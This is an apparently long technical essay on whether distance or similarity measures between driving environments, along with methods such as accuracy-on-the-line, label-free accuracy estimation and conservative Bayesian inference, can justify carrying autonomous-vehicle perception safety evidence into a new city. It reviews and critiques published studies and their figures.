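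Cody and colleagues use the example of a network that learned to recognise aircraft in about 22,000 images of Southern California and then had to recognise them in about 10,000 images of Northern California. Its accuracy in the north was about 93%, below the target of 98%. To measure the distance between the two sets of images, they passed the images through a standard image network, compressed the features, fitted a mixture of bell curves to them and compared the results. To set the threshold, they split the southern images into several parts and measured the distances between the parts.

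They conclude that the north lies outside the envelope, but their figures hardly support this. The average is −11.8 for the threshold and −12.1 for the north, a difference much smaller than the spread around either average. They also call the values Kullback-Leibler divergences, which cannot be negative. The values must therefore be on some other scale, apparently one where lower numbers mean a greater distance.

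The way the threshold is set is a more general problem. It is based on distances between parts of the southern data, which measure how much those data vary, so it can show that a new place looks unusual. But it is unrelated to how many errors a user can accept. Deriving a threshold from the bound would require subtracting ε_S and C from the permitted error rate, and the theory can't provide a useful value of C.

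Cody and colleagues also compare the two regions in a space that people can interpret. They divide twelve colour statistics, such as average redness, into three levels each and pair every level with "plane" or "no plane", which gives 72 combinations. The southern images contain 60 of these and the northern images 67. Eight of the northern combinations (12%) are missing in the south, while only one southern combination (2%) is missing in the north.

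This comparison has a direction, whereas total variation, like any ordinary distance, gives the same number both ways. The direction is useful for transferring evidence, because test results from the north cover almost everything that occurs in the south, but the reverse is less true. However, the comparison counts only whether a combination is present, so one image of a rare combination is enough to remove it from the list.

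### Weighting conditions by their effect

A distance that is useful for safety has to weight conditions by their effect on this system. Kaiser and colleagues use weights when they combine several attributes into one score, but in their example they base the weights on what matters to the customer.

Even a little knowledge of p(s) can give the company a tighter bound. If the failure probability is between 0.001 and 0.02 in every condition, a total variation of 0.2 can raise R by at most 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.0038. The failure rate in both Norton and Weston is then at most 0.0069, compared with Ben-David's bound of 0.2031.

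To distinguish the two cities, the company can use the Wasserstein distance and set the cost of moving a share of encounters from one condition to another to the difference in failure probability:

c(s, t) = |p(s) − p(t)|

To turn the home city into Norton, the company moves 10% of encounters from clear weather to rain and 10% from clear weather to night, which gives a distance of 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.019 = 0.0020. To turn it into Weston, the company moves 20% from clear weather to rain, which gives a distance of 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. These distances equal the increases in R, and Norton is now ten times as far from the home city as Weston.

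If p(s) is known for the new city, calculating R directly is the better choice for a decision about the overall failure rate. The distance is never smaller than the change in R, and it adds information when changes cancel out. For example, a city with 52% clear weather, 39% rain and 9% night would have a failure rate of 0.0031, the same as at home, because a little less night driving makes up for a lot more rain. The weighted distance would be 0.00036, which shows that the same average comes from a different mix.

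The company can also use other weights. For example, if a failure at night is more likely to kill someone, it can multiply each p(s) by the expected severity before it calculates the costs. Any of these weights are only as accurate as the estimates of p(s).

A condition that doesn't occur in the home city has no measured weight. If 1% of encounters in the new city are in snow, this adds only 0.01 to the total variation. But if the system fails in all of these encounters, they add 0.01 to R, which is more than three times the home city's overall failure rate.

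### When the failure probability changes too

The calculations for Norton and Weston assume that p(s) is the same in every city and that only the frequencies differ, so "night" has to be as hard for the system in Weston as it is at home.

That can easily be false if the description of the conditions leaves something out. Let u be an unlisted factor, such as street lighting. The failure probability in a condition is then an average over that factor:

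p(s) = Σ P(u | s) p(s, u)

Here P(u | s) is how often each value of the unlisted factor occurs in condition s, and it depends on the city as much as on the system. Suppose the system fails in 1% of night encounters on lit streets and 11% on unlit ones. At home, 90% of night encounters are on lit streets, so the night failure rate is the familiar 2%. In Weston only half are, so the rate is 6%.

Weston's overall failure rate is therefore 0.0073, not 0.0033. The company expected Weston to be safer than Norton, but its failure rate is higher. The distances based on the three conditions, including the weighted one, would not change, because 10% of Weston's driving is still at night.

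Listing street lighting as a factor would solve this case, but no such list is complete. Kaiser and colleagues mention pedestrians' poses and small details of the road surface, which could also differ between cities.

Working with images instead of conditions requires a different assumption. Breitholtz and Johansson assume that the same image has the same correct label in both environments, and they point out that this cannot be verified statistically. It would be false if annotators in one city marked scooter riders as pedestrians and annotators in the other marked them as cyclists.

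Clustering a network's features, as in slice discovery, may help the company find the missing factor, because images from unlit streets would probably form a cluster that is larger in Weston than at home. White taxis could form a cluster too, so the company would still have to measure how often the system fails on unlit streets.

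## Does a small distance mean that perception will work as well?

Ben-David's bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful, but a distance could still predict performance well in practice. To test this, researchers can train a network in one environment, then measure its accuracy in many others and calculate the distance to each. They fit a rule to some of these environments, such as "accuracy falls by 2 points per unit of distance", and check how well it predicts accuracy in the rest.

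The prediction errors have to be compared with those of a simple guess, such as "accuracy will be the same as in the home environment". The held-out environments also have to differ in kind from the ones used for fitting. A rule fitted to nine strengths of artificial fog will probably work for a tenth strength, but it may fail in snow.

### Distance and accuracy on photographs

Deng and Zheng (2020) ran an early version of this experiment in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* They made 1,600 altered collections from labelled photographs of 12 kinds of object by pasting the objects onto random backgrounds and applying changes such as rotation and brightness adjustment. The classifier's accuracy tended to be lower on collections further from the training photographs in Fréchet distance, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

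They fitted two rules to 1,000 of these collections and tested them on three real ones. One rule used only the distance. The other, a small neural network, also used the average and spread of the image features.

| Real collection | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted from distance and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
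| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |

Distance alone put the three collections in exactly the wrong order. Caltech was both the furthest from the training photographs and the easiest, because its objects stand out against plain backgrounds that the training photographs lack.

The second rule has a typical error of 3.0 points, but guessing 89.5% for all three collections would have given the same error (although nobody could have known that number in advance). The evidence from handwritten and printed digits is stronger. There the true accuracies were 25% and 64%, and the rule was off by only 1.5 points, compared with 9.9 for the distance alone.

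Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) set a harder test in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They fitted their rules to photographs with artificial corruptions, then used them to predict accuracy on other corruptions and on natural changes, such as sketches and video frames. They kept similar changes in the same group, so that no rule was tested on a near-copy of the changes it was fitted to.

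Their own method uses the network's confidence. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time in its home city, with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence in a new city is 86%. Average confidence is 8 points lower in the new city, so the simplest version of their method subtracts 8 points from 90% and predicts an accuracy of 82%. Using confidence itself as the prediction would give 86%. The subtraction corrects for overconfidence that is the same everywhere.

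| Prediction method | Average error, held-out corruptions | Average error, natural changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy stays the same | 33 points | 23 points |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | More than 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences, with a fitted rule | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Guillory and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance predicted performance as well as any other measure on artificial corruptions. On natural changes, it and the other distances they tried did worse than the model's average confidence. A team that checked its similarity measure only on filtered images would miss this.

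The difference of confidences can also give poor predictions. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that people chose because a network got them wrong, accuracy fell by 87 points and its prediction was off by 39 points.

### A line that needs labels

Researchers have found a different regularity by keeping the two environments fixed and varying the network. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 networks and simpler models and tested them on pairs of datasets. The models did worse on the new dataset, but their accuracy on the old one predicted how much worse almost perfectly. For several pairs, including one with a fog filter, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained about 99% of the variation.

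The line is straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the simple mathematical model that Miller and colleagues use to explain the trend,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where a gets smaller as the classes move closer together or the noise grows. With a = 0.7, a network that scores 95% at home scores 87.5% in the new environment, and one that scores 99% at home scores 94.8%.

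A company that has already tested several software versions in two cities could use this to predict the next version's accuracy in one city from its accuracy in the other. But the company needs labelled images from both cities to draw the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) tries to avoid this by using how often two networks agree, which can be measured without labels. That is risky when networks make the same mistakes, like the five detectors that all missed the same stop sign.

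The line also fails in some cases. Networks that were 95% accurate at recognising tumours in tissue images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. With one kind of random pixel noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that networks that do better in familiar conditions do worse in new ones. The hospital case is the most worrying for a robotaxi company, because a new hospital brings different equipment and procedures, much as a new city brings different streets.

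### What unlabelled images leave open

Even a better method would need an assumption to predict accuracy from unlabelled images alone, as an invented example shows. A network processes 1,000 image patches and reports a pedestrian wherever it finds an upright shape. In its home environment, 200 patches contain an upright shape, and 160 of those are pedestrians. The network misses another 40 pedestrians who are crouching or half hidden.

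In a new city, 500 of 1,000 patches contain an upright shape. This could be covariate shift, in which upright shapes of every kind are more common than in the home city, but each is just as likely to be a pedestrian. It could also be label shift, in which pedestrians are more common, but each is just as likely to look upright.

| | Home | New city, covariate shift | New city, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
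| Upright shapes | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 425 | 600 |
| Missed pedestrians | 40 | 25 | 120 |
| False alarms | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| All errors | 8.0% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so we cannot calculate from them which case is true. The overall error rate is nearly the same in both, but the number of missed pedestrians differs by a factor of almost five.

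*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited unlabeled images from a new environment are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there. Doing so also requires assumptions strong enough to fix how the correct labels depend on the images in that environment.

They also propose a practical method for predicting the error rate in a new city. Using labelled images from home, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals the network's error rate. If the network gets 5% of home images wrong, 5% of home images fall below the threshold. If 9% of images from the new city fall below the same threshold, the method predicts a 9% error rate there.

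This works well on many datasets. The average error was 0.8 points on newly collected versions of a standard photo dataset and 2.7 points on satellite images from later years. But it was 6.6 to 18.3 points when familiar classes contained new kinds of members. A detector whose "cyclist" class had only included people on bicycles would have this problem if the class also had to cover people on electric scooters.

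### Tests on driving data

Road scenes add difficulties that are mostly absent from photograph collections. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes, and tested them on data from elsewhere. The scores are intersection over union (IoU), in percent.

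| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 82.5 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 72.8 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 59.4 | 52.8 | 68.8 |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9 | 47.6 | 57.5 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1 | 42.0 | 57.3 |

Geography did not predict performance well. KITTI-360 and A2D2 both come from Germany, but every network did much better on KITTI-360, even though the aspect ratio of its images is almost twice that of Cityscapes images. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that labeling is one likely reason. The KITTI-360 annotators followed the Cityscapes rules, while A2D2 divides some classes more finely. Part of the drop on A2D2 may therefore come from differences in labeling, which would not endanger anyone on the road.

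The drop also depends on the network. PSPNet scored 36 points lower on the American images than on the Cityscapes test images, and DeepLab with ResNet scored 24 points lower. PSPNet was the best of the three networks on the Cityscapes images but the worst on the American ones. Any distance calculated from the images alone, or from weather and road type, would be the same for all three networks.

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found similar problems with object detectors. Scores dropped sharply when detectors were tested on a different dataset, even when only shared classes counted. One detector's score fell from 0.198 on its own data to 0.020 on Cityscapes. The drops also depended on direction, so a detector trained on A may do well on B while one trained on B does badly on A. An ordinary distance can't predict this difference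 because it is the same in both directions.

Two other tests compared distances with the performance of object detectors, but their purpose was to find which set of artificial images would train the best detector for real ones. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) found that no family of measures was predictive on all its datasets, and that the direction of the relationship changed between them. In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026), sets that were more distant according to several Wasserstein distances trained better detectors rather than worse ones. The paper's proposed remedy is to compare only images with a similar number, size and mix of objects. That seems sensible for comparing cities too, since otherwise a busy street and an empty one look different for reasons unrelated to the camera or the weather.

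Other researchers estimate performance from the network's behaviour. *LanePerf* (2025) adapts five methods from image classification to lane detection, to avoid costly test drives in each new place. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses why average confidence tends to overestimate a radar detector's performance when conditions change. It proposes comparing the mix of classes in the detector's output with the mix in the training labels instead. If a new district really does have more pedestrians, this method could mistake the change for a fault in the detector, a weakness that Garg's result would lead us to expect.

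### Why dangerous misses are harder to predict

Suppose a detector gets 5% of objects wrong at home and 6% in a new city, and the pedestrians it misses in the car's path rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of all objects. This tenfold increase adds only 0.09 points to the overall error rate. The best method in Guillory's test was off by 5 points on average, more than 50 times as much.

Rare cases also have little effect on distances between whole sets of images. Suppose that a feature has a standard deviation of 1, and that one image in 1,000 shows something new and lies five standard deviations from the rest. This adds about 0.0002 to the Fréchet distance. If the new city's images are all slightly brighter, and this shifts the same feature by half a standard deviation, it adds 0.25. The harmless change in brightness therefore adds about 1,400 times as much to the distance as the rare case, which might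 lead to a death.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that even a perfect prediction of average precision would not give a car's miss rate, because the car uses one particular confidence threshold. The project tries to choose a threshold for each kind of weather, with a statistical limit on the share of missed objects. This requires labelled images from each kind of weather, and they are scarce. One well-known set of real foggy scenes has 101 images. If a detector made no mistakes on them, that result would establish, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on fewer than 2.9% of such images.

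Missed objects are also difficult for methods that rely on a detector's output. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) evaluates a detector using its predictions, but there may be no prediction to evaluate for a pedestrian the detector misses completely.

Harmful failures can be predictable if earlier tests have shown where they occur. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 runs, the robot succeeded 90.4% of the time, failed harmlessly 4.2% of the time and collided 5.5% of the time. All the collisions occurred with goals at least 38 inches away. If nothing else changes, an environment with only nearer goals should therefore have no collisions, and one with goals evenly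 spread between 30 and 50 inches should have a collision rate of about 13.7%. The paper reports that reweighting the test results like this gave accurate predictions for four new environments.

However, three numbers fully described each of the robot's situations. O'Brien and colleagues say that images don't meet this condition, because many different pixel patterns can show the same thing. An unlisted factor can then change the failure rate, as street lighting did in Weston.

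### One strange image or a whole city

Some cars could carry a detector of unfamiliar input, a program that checks during driving whether the current image resembles the training data. Henriksson and colleagues tested one based on the Mahalanobis distance. For each class, they calculated the mean μ and covariance S of the network's outputs on training pixels that it had labelled correctly. The distance of a new output o is

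√((o − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (o − μ))

which measures how far o is from the mean, relative to how much the outputs normally vary in that direction. The program rejects pixels whose distance is too large.

They then required, as an example, that the remaining pixels have an IoU of at least 85% and that at least half of all pixels remain. DeepLab with ResNet could keep 93% of the pixels in the Karlsruhe test images, 43% in A2D2 and 0.6% in the American images. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried 60 thresholds on each image, which a moving car could not do.

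The detector was also less reliable on the American images, where the car would need it most. For the same network, its score for separating right from wrong pixels fell from 0.88 on Cityscapes to 0.73 on the American images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that unfamiliar images were easier to detect when they harmed performance more. These results are compatible because it can be easy to tell that a whole image is strange but hard to tell which parts of it the network has labelled wrongly.

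Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would not be enough to determine whether a new city is safe. The extra night driving in Norton raises the failure rate even if no image there looks unfamiliar. White taxis, on the other hand, might set off constant alarms without causing any missed pedestrians. An alarm can trigger a car to slow down at a particular moment, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in the city.

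### When a similarity measure could count as evidence

As in any controlled experiment, a company that wants to use similarity in a safety argument should first write down a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "the system will miss 0.4% of pedestrians within 50 metres in the new city". It should fix the distance, the network version and the labelling rules before anyone sees the results.

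The company then needs a record of such predictions in whole cities that it did not use to fit the rule. Thousands of images from one city still count as one environment. If the new city is like a random draw from the same group as n earlier ones, the chance that its prediction error is larger than all the earlier errors is 1/(n + 1). With the three real photograph collections in Deng and Zheng's test, that chance is one in four. To reduce it to 5%, the company needs 19 earlier cities. A company that chooses its next city because it is unusual, for example its first with snow, can't use this argument.

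The prediction errors also have to be small compared with the permitted failure rate. Suppose the limit is 1%, the prediction for the new city is 0.4%, and the worst underestimate in the 19 earlier cities was 0.5 points. The company can then claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.9%. If the worst underestimate had been 5 points, the company could only claim a rate of at most 5.4%, which wouldn't show that the new city is within the limit, however strongly distance correlates with performance.

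Such a record would require about 57,000 labelled encounters, because measuring a failure rate of 0.4% with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points takes about 3,000 in each of the 19 cities. The company could instead measure the failure rate in the new city directly with about 3,000 encounters. Relying on similarity would therefore save labelling only for a company that plans to enter many cities, and only if the record still holds after the next software update.

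## How much evidence can be carried into a new environment?

A similarity measure could help a company decide how much its old test results still count in a new city. The company would still test there, but it would need fewer new results.

Full reuse treats the home city's record as if the car had driven it in the new city. In the invented towns from earlier, this would put town B's failure rate at 0.68%, when it is really 2.12%. No reuse discards the whole record, including good evidence about dry days. The general safety standard IEC 61508 is close to no reuse. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They object that small changes seldom ruin a system, so the old record is only a little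 less relevant.

A company can easily reuse part of its evidence when it knows p(s) for each condition and has reason to think that p(s) stays the same, because it can then reweight the old results. Often, though, the record is only a count of encounters without a failure, which the company can't reweight.

### The belief that a new environment is no worse

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a way to give such a record partial weight. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability for every possible value of the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior. CBI needs only a few statements that an assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), for example, uses an 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. CBI then calculates the lowest confidence given by any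 prior that fits those statements.

"Confidence" here means the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given the assessor's beliefs and the results. In the zero-failure formula, it meant how unlikely a bad system was to pass the test.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails in at most 0.0001 of encounters, and wants to show that it fails in at most 0.001. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts 80% of the probability at a failure rate of 0.0001 and the other 20% just above 0.001, because a system that only slightly exceeds the limit is the hardest to detect. The initial odds that the system is acceptable are therefore 4 to 1. The probability of 200 encounters without a failure is 0.980 at the lower rate and 0.819 at the higher one, so such a run raises the odds to 4 × 0.980/0.819 = 4.8 to 1, or 82.7% confidence. Reaching 95% takes about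 1,730 failure-free encounters in total.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add evidence from a second environment. Their example is one car with unchanged software in one city, in winter (A) and then in summer (B). The unknown failure probabilities per scenario are X_A and X_B, and the assessor states three beliefs:

P(X_A ≤ ε) = θ, P(X_B ≤ ε) = θ, P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

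| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | A low failure probability that the developers probably achieved | 0.0001 |
| θ | Confidence that they achieved it, in each season | 0.8 |
| φ | Confidence that summer is no worse than winter | 0.9 |
| p_r | The limit that the car must meet in summer | 0.001 |

After n_A clean winter scenarios and n_B clean summer ones, Bayes' rule weights each pair of values (x_A, x_B) by the probability of those results, (1 − x_A)^n_A × (1 − x_B)^n_B. The reported confidence is the lowest value of P(X_B ≤ p_r) over all priors that satisfy the three beliefs.

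Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 clean summer scenarios give a confidence of 0.844 without any winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios added. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so a winter scenario provides roughly an eighth as much evidence as a summer one.

These figures are not quite consistent. Without winter evidence, the single-season calculation above gives 0.827, and by that calculation a rise from 0.844 to 0.899 would take about 550 more summer scenarios, not 120. A formula that Salako and colleagues published for the same three beliefs gives 0.847 with the winter evidence. The gain from 0.827 to 0.847 is equivalent to adding about 160 summer scenarios. The figure of 120 scenarios is therefore about the right size, but 0.899 looks too high for a method whose main advantage is a guaranteed lower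 bound. The 2026 paper leaves out the proof and refers to earlier ones, so it isn't clear where the difference comes from.

### When more winter evidence stops helping

The formula from 2021 has a stranger consequence. With 200 clean summer scenarios and the values above, it gives:

| Clean winter scenarios | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 0.827 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.755 | 0.053 |

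Beyond about 2,200 scenarios, good news from winter lowers the confidence in summer. The worst prior explains why. It spreads the probability over four cases:

| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 70% |
| 0 | Just above 0.001 | 10% |
| Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% |

A single clean winter scenario rules out the last case, in which the car always fails in winter but is good in summer, so the confidence drops at first. Further clean scenarios make the third case less likely, and the confidence recovers. But a very long clean record fits best with a car that never fails in winter, and in this prior such a car is too dangerous in summer. The assessor's belief that summer is probably no worse than winter doesn't prevent this, because the prior can still place all the remaining doubt on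 the case where winter is safest.

The same thing happens when a company takes its cars to a new city. In an example from Salako and colleagues, the company wants 95% confidence that its cars cause at most one fatal event per 100 million miles there. It is 90% confident that they are a hundred times safer than that in each city. Without the old city's record, it needs 75.5 million clean miles in the new one. If it is also 95% confident that the new city is no worse, 460 million clean miles in the old city reduce the requirement to about 17 million, by their formula. Ten billion clean miles in the old city would raise the requirement to 112 million, more than the company would need with no record there.

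No company would accept that conclusion, and it would be right not to, because its real belief is usually stronger. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the stronger belief "unconditional improvement". It means that the new situation is no worse with probability φ whatever the old failure rate turns out to be. Evidence that winter is very safe then no longer suggests that summer is dangerous. In their results, the confidence rises steadily with n_A and levels off at

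φ(1 − ε)^n_B / (φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p_r)^n_B)

With the values of the winter example, this limit is exactly φ = 0.9 before any summer scenarios and 0.915 after 200. Winter driving can convince an assessor that the car is safe in winter, but only summer driving can remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also describe their winter evidence as saturating, but the belief they write down is the weaker one, under which the confidence eventually falls.

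The stronger belief may be justified for a change of season. If p(s) is the same in both seasons and difficult conditions are more frequent in winter, summer must have the lower failure rate, however good the car is. The doubt is then whether those two assumptions hold.

### Where φ comes from

φ matters more than any other number in the calculation. Suppose the company has unlimited clean evidence from winter, holds the stronger belief, and needs 95% confidence for summer.

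| φ | Clean summer scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 1,340 |
| 0.90 | About 830 |
| 0.95 | None |

Raising φ from 0.90 to 0.95 saves as much testing as 830 clean scenarios, and an assessor can do it by changing one digit.

In the published example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. These figures support the belief that summer is no worse than winter, but they don't determine how strong that belief should be. If the car fails in 0.5% of adverse scenarios and 0.01% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.079% in winter and 0.054% in summer. But adverse summer scenarios might involve low sun where winter ones involve rain. If the car fails in 0.9% of the adverse summer scenarios, its overall summer rate is 0.090%, which is worse than winter. The two seasons are equal when the failure rate in adverse scenarios is about 1.5 times as high in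 summer as in winter. φ is the probability that the summer rate stays below that point, and the two exposure figures contain no information about it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to base φ on their measure of how representative a test suite is. This would make the comparison more systematic, but the measure is a distance that is the same in both directions, so it can't show which environment is harder. Salako and colleagues suggest using the history of how often changes that seemed harmless turned out to be harmful. For moves between cities, such a history would need data from many cities, as the record of prediction errors did.

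The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. This is reasonable for collisions, but a missed pedestrian often leaves no trace in the log. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with uncertain records by calculating the confidence for each possible version of the record and keeping the lowest. In one of its examples, which has two failures of uncertain type, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero no matter how many correct classifications follow.

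### Learning how much one city counts for another

Conservative Bayesian inference represents the relation between two places as a single number. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, by Doyeon Jang, tries to learn the relation from data on many places. The method is meant for insurers, who have to set a price when robotaxis enter a new city, such as Boston, before the cars have driven there.

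Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
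| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights come from credibility theory, a long-established method in insurance. An insurer estimates a city's rate as a blend of the city's own record and the average of all cities, with weight

Z = w/(w + K)

on the city's own record, where w is the number of miles there. K is large when chance moves a city's rate a lot and small when cities truly differ. The published weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record counts for half. In this classical version, every other city counts in the same way, whether it resembles the city in question or not.

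Jang's larger model drops that restriction. It describes the crash rate λ as

log λ = β₀ + xβ + α + γ + δ

Here β₀ sets the base rate and x holds six described conditions, such as the shares of driving at night and in rain. The other terms are the effects of the city (α) and the software version (γ), and the interaction between the two (δ). If cities are "exchangeable", their effects are independent, so knowing San Francisco's α does not help estimate Boston's. The learned version instead gives similar cities similar effects.

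To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagonal cells, each about 460 metres across. Each cell's features include road lengths, junctions, traffic signals, population density, how residents commute, land use, and past crashes by human drivers. A small neural network turns these features into an embedding of 32 numbers. Jang trained the network to give cells with nearly the same human crash rate embeddings that are close together. A city's embedding is the average of its cells' embeddings, and the similarity of two cities falls as the distance between their embeddings grows.

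This model is the Gaussian process used earlier to estimate the failure rate between tested levels of rain, with cities in place of rain rates. If only one city has a record, and the new city has a similarity of s to it, the best estimate of the new city's effect is sα, where α is the recorded city's effect, and the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 − s²). Boston and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.87, so San Francisco's record alone would roughly halve the standard deviation of Boston's effect.

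### Does the learned similarity predict anything?

Jang tested the model by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its number of crashes from the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true number, so values closer to zero are better.

| City left out | Exchangeable cities | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.63 | −6.95 |
| Phoenix | −5.78 | −5.95 |
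| Los Angeles | −7.62 | −7.43 |
| Austin | −8.16 | −9.84 |
| **Total** | **−28.19** | **−30.17** |

Both models did far better than a single rate for all cities, which scored −133.16. But the model with learned similarity did not beat the one that treats cities as exchangeable. Jang notes that the ranking of these models changes with the random numbers used in fitting, so the result is best read as a tie.

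Most of the learned model's deficit comes from Austin. This may be because Austin has the highest crash rate of the four cities in the table and Phoenix the lowest, even though their similarity of 0.91 is the highest Jang reports for any pair. Some of the gap in crash rates may be an artefact of how Jang split the miles. Jang used each city's share of Waymo's cumulative total, which probably gives too few recent miles to Austin, where the service is newer, and too many to Phoenix.

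How closely Boston resembles each city also makes little difference, because the fitted city effects are all close to zero. They lie between −0.02 and 0.09, so they account for differences of only about 10% in the crash rate, although the observed rates differ by a factor of 3.5. With six described conditions and only four cities, the conditions can fit almost any pattern.

More cities could settle the question. Jang simulated cities whose crash rates follow the learned similarity and found that about twelve would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over a simpler measure based on straight-line distance between the described conditions. This assumes the learned similarity is correct, and if human crashes are a poor guide to where robotaxis crash, there would be no advantage to detect. Jang acknowledges that the embedding may miss risks specific to automated cars, such as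 construction zones.

### Forecasts below every observed rate

The model's forecasts for three new cities are surprisingly low.

| City | Median forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Median × 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

All three medians are below the lowest rate observed anywhere, 2.90 in Phoenix. Nothing about the new cities explains this. The published formula for a new city adds up the base rate, the described conditions and the city effect, but leaves out the software version. One version label accounts for about 99% of the crash records, and its fitted effect is 1.81, which multiplies the crash rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. The forecasts therefore describe a car with an average version effect that hardly any of the recorded cars had. The last column restores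 the missing factor, and the results fall within the range of the observed cities. (This is only approximate, because the model estimates the base rate and the version effect together.)

The version effect may not reflect safety. Waymo doesn't publish mileage by version, so a version could seem dangerous only because most cars have it.

An insurer who set premiums directly from the forecasts would charge far too little. Jang shows how the forecasts would change after a first million miles with zero, one or three crashes, and treats one crash as the expected result. At the four cities' average rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles, there is an 81% chance of more than three crashes in that distance.

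The width of the intervals also depends partly on the choice of prior. Jang started with a standard prior for how much cities differ, found that the intervals spanned several orders of magnitude, and switched to a tighter prior. CBI is designed to avoid this kind of assumption, but its caution has a drawback, as the winter example showed.

The model is also a problem for judging a perception system because, like Waymo's own figures, it counts crashes of the whole vehicle, whoever was at fault. The crash rate is more than ten times the rate of liability claims that an earlier study found for Waymo, so even the insurer needs different data. In principle, the same model could use missed pedestrians per thousand encounters, but someone would first have to measure those in a dozen cities.

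### Widening the domain in stages

Until such data exist, it is safer to carry evidence over condition by condition than city by city. A company can compare the two environments to find which conditions are new, run experiments under those conditions, and add each one to the safe domain only if the results support it.

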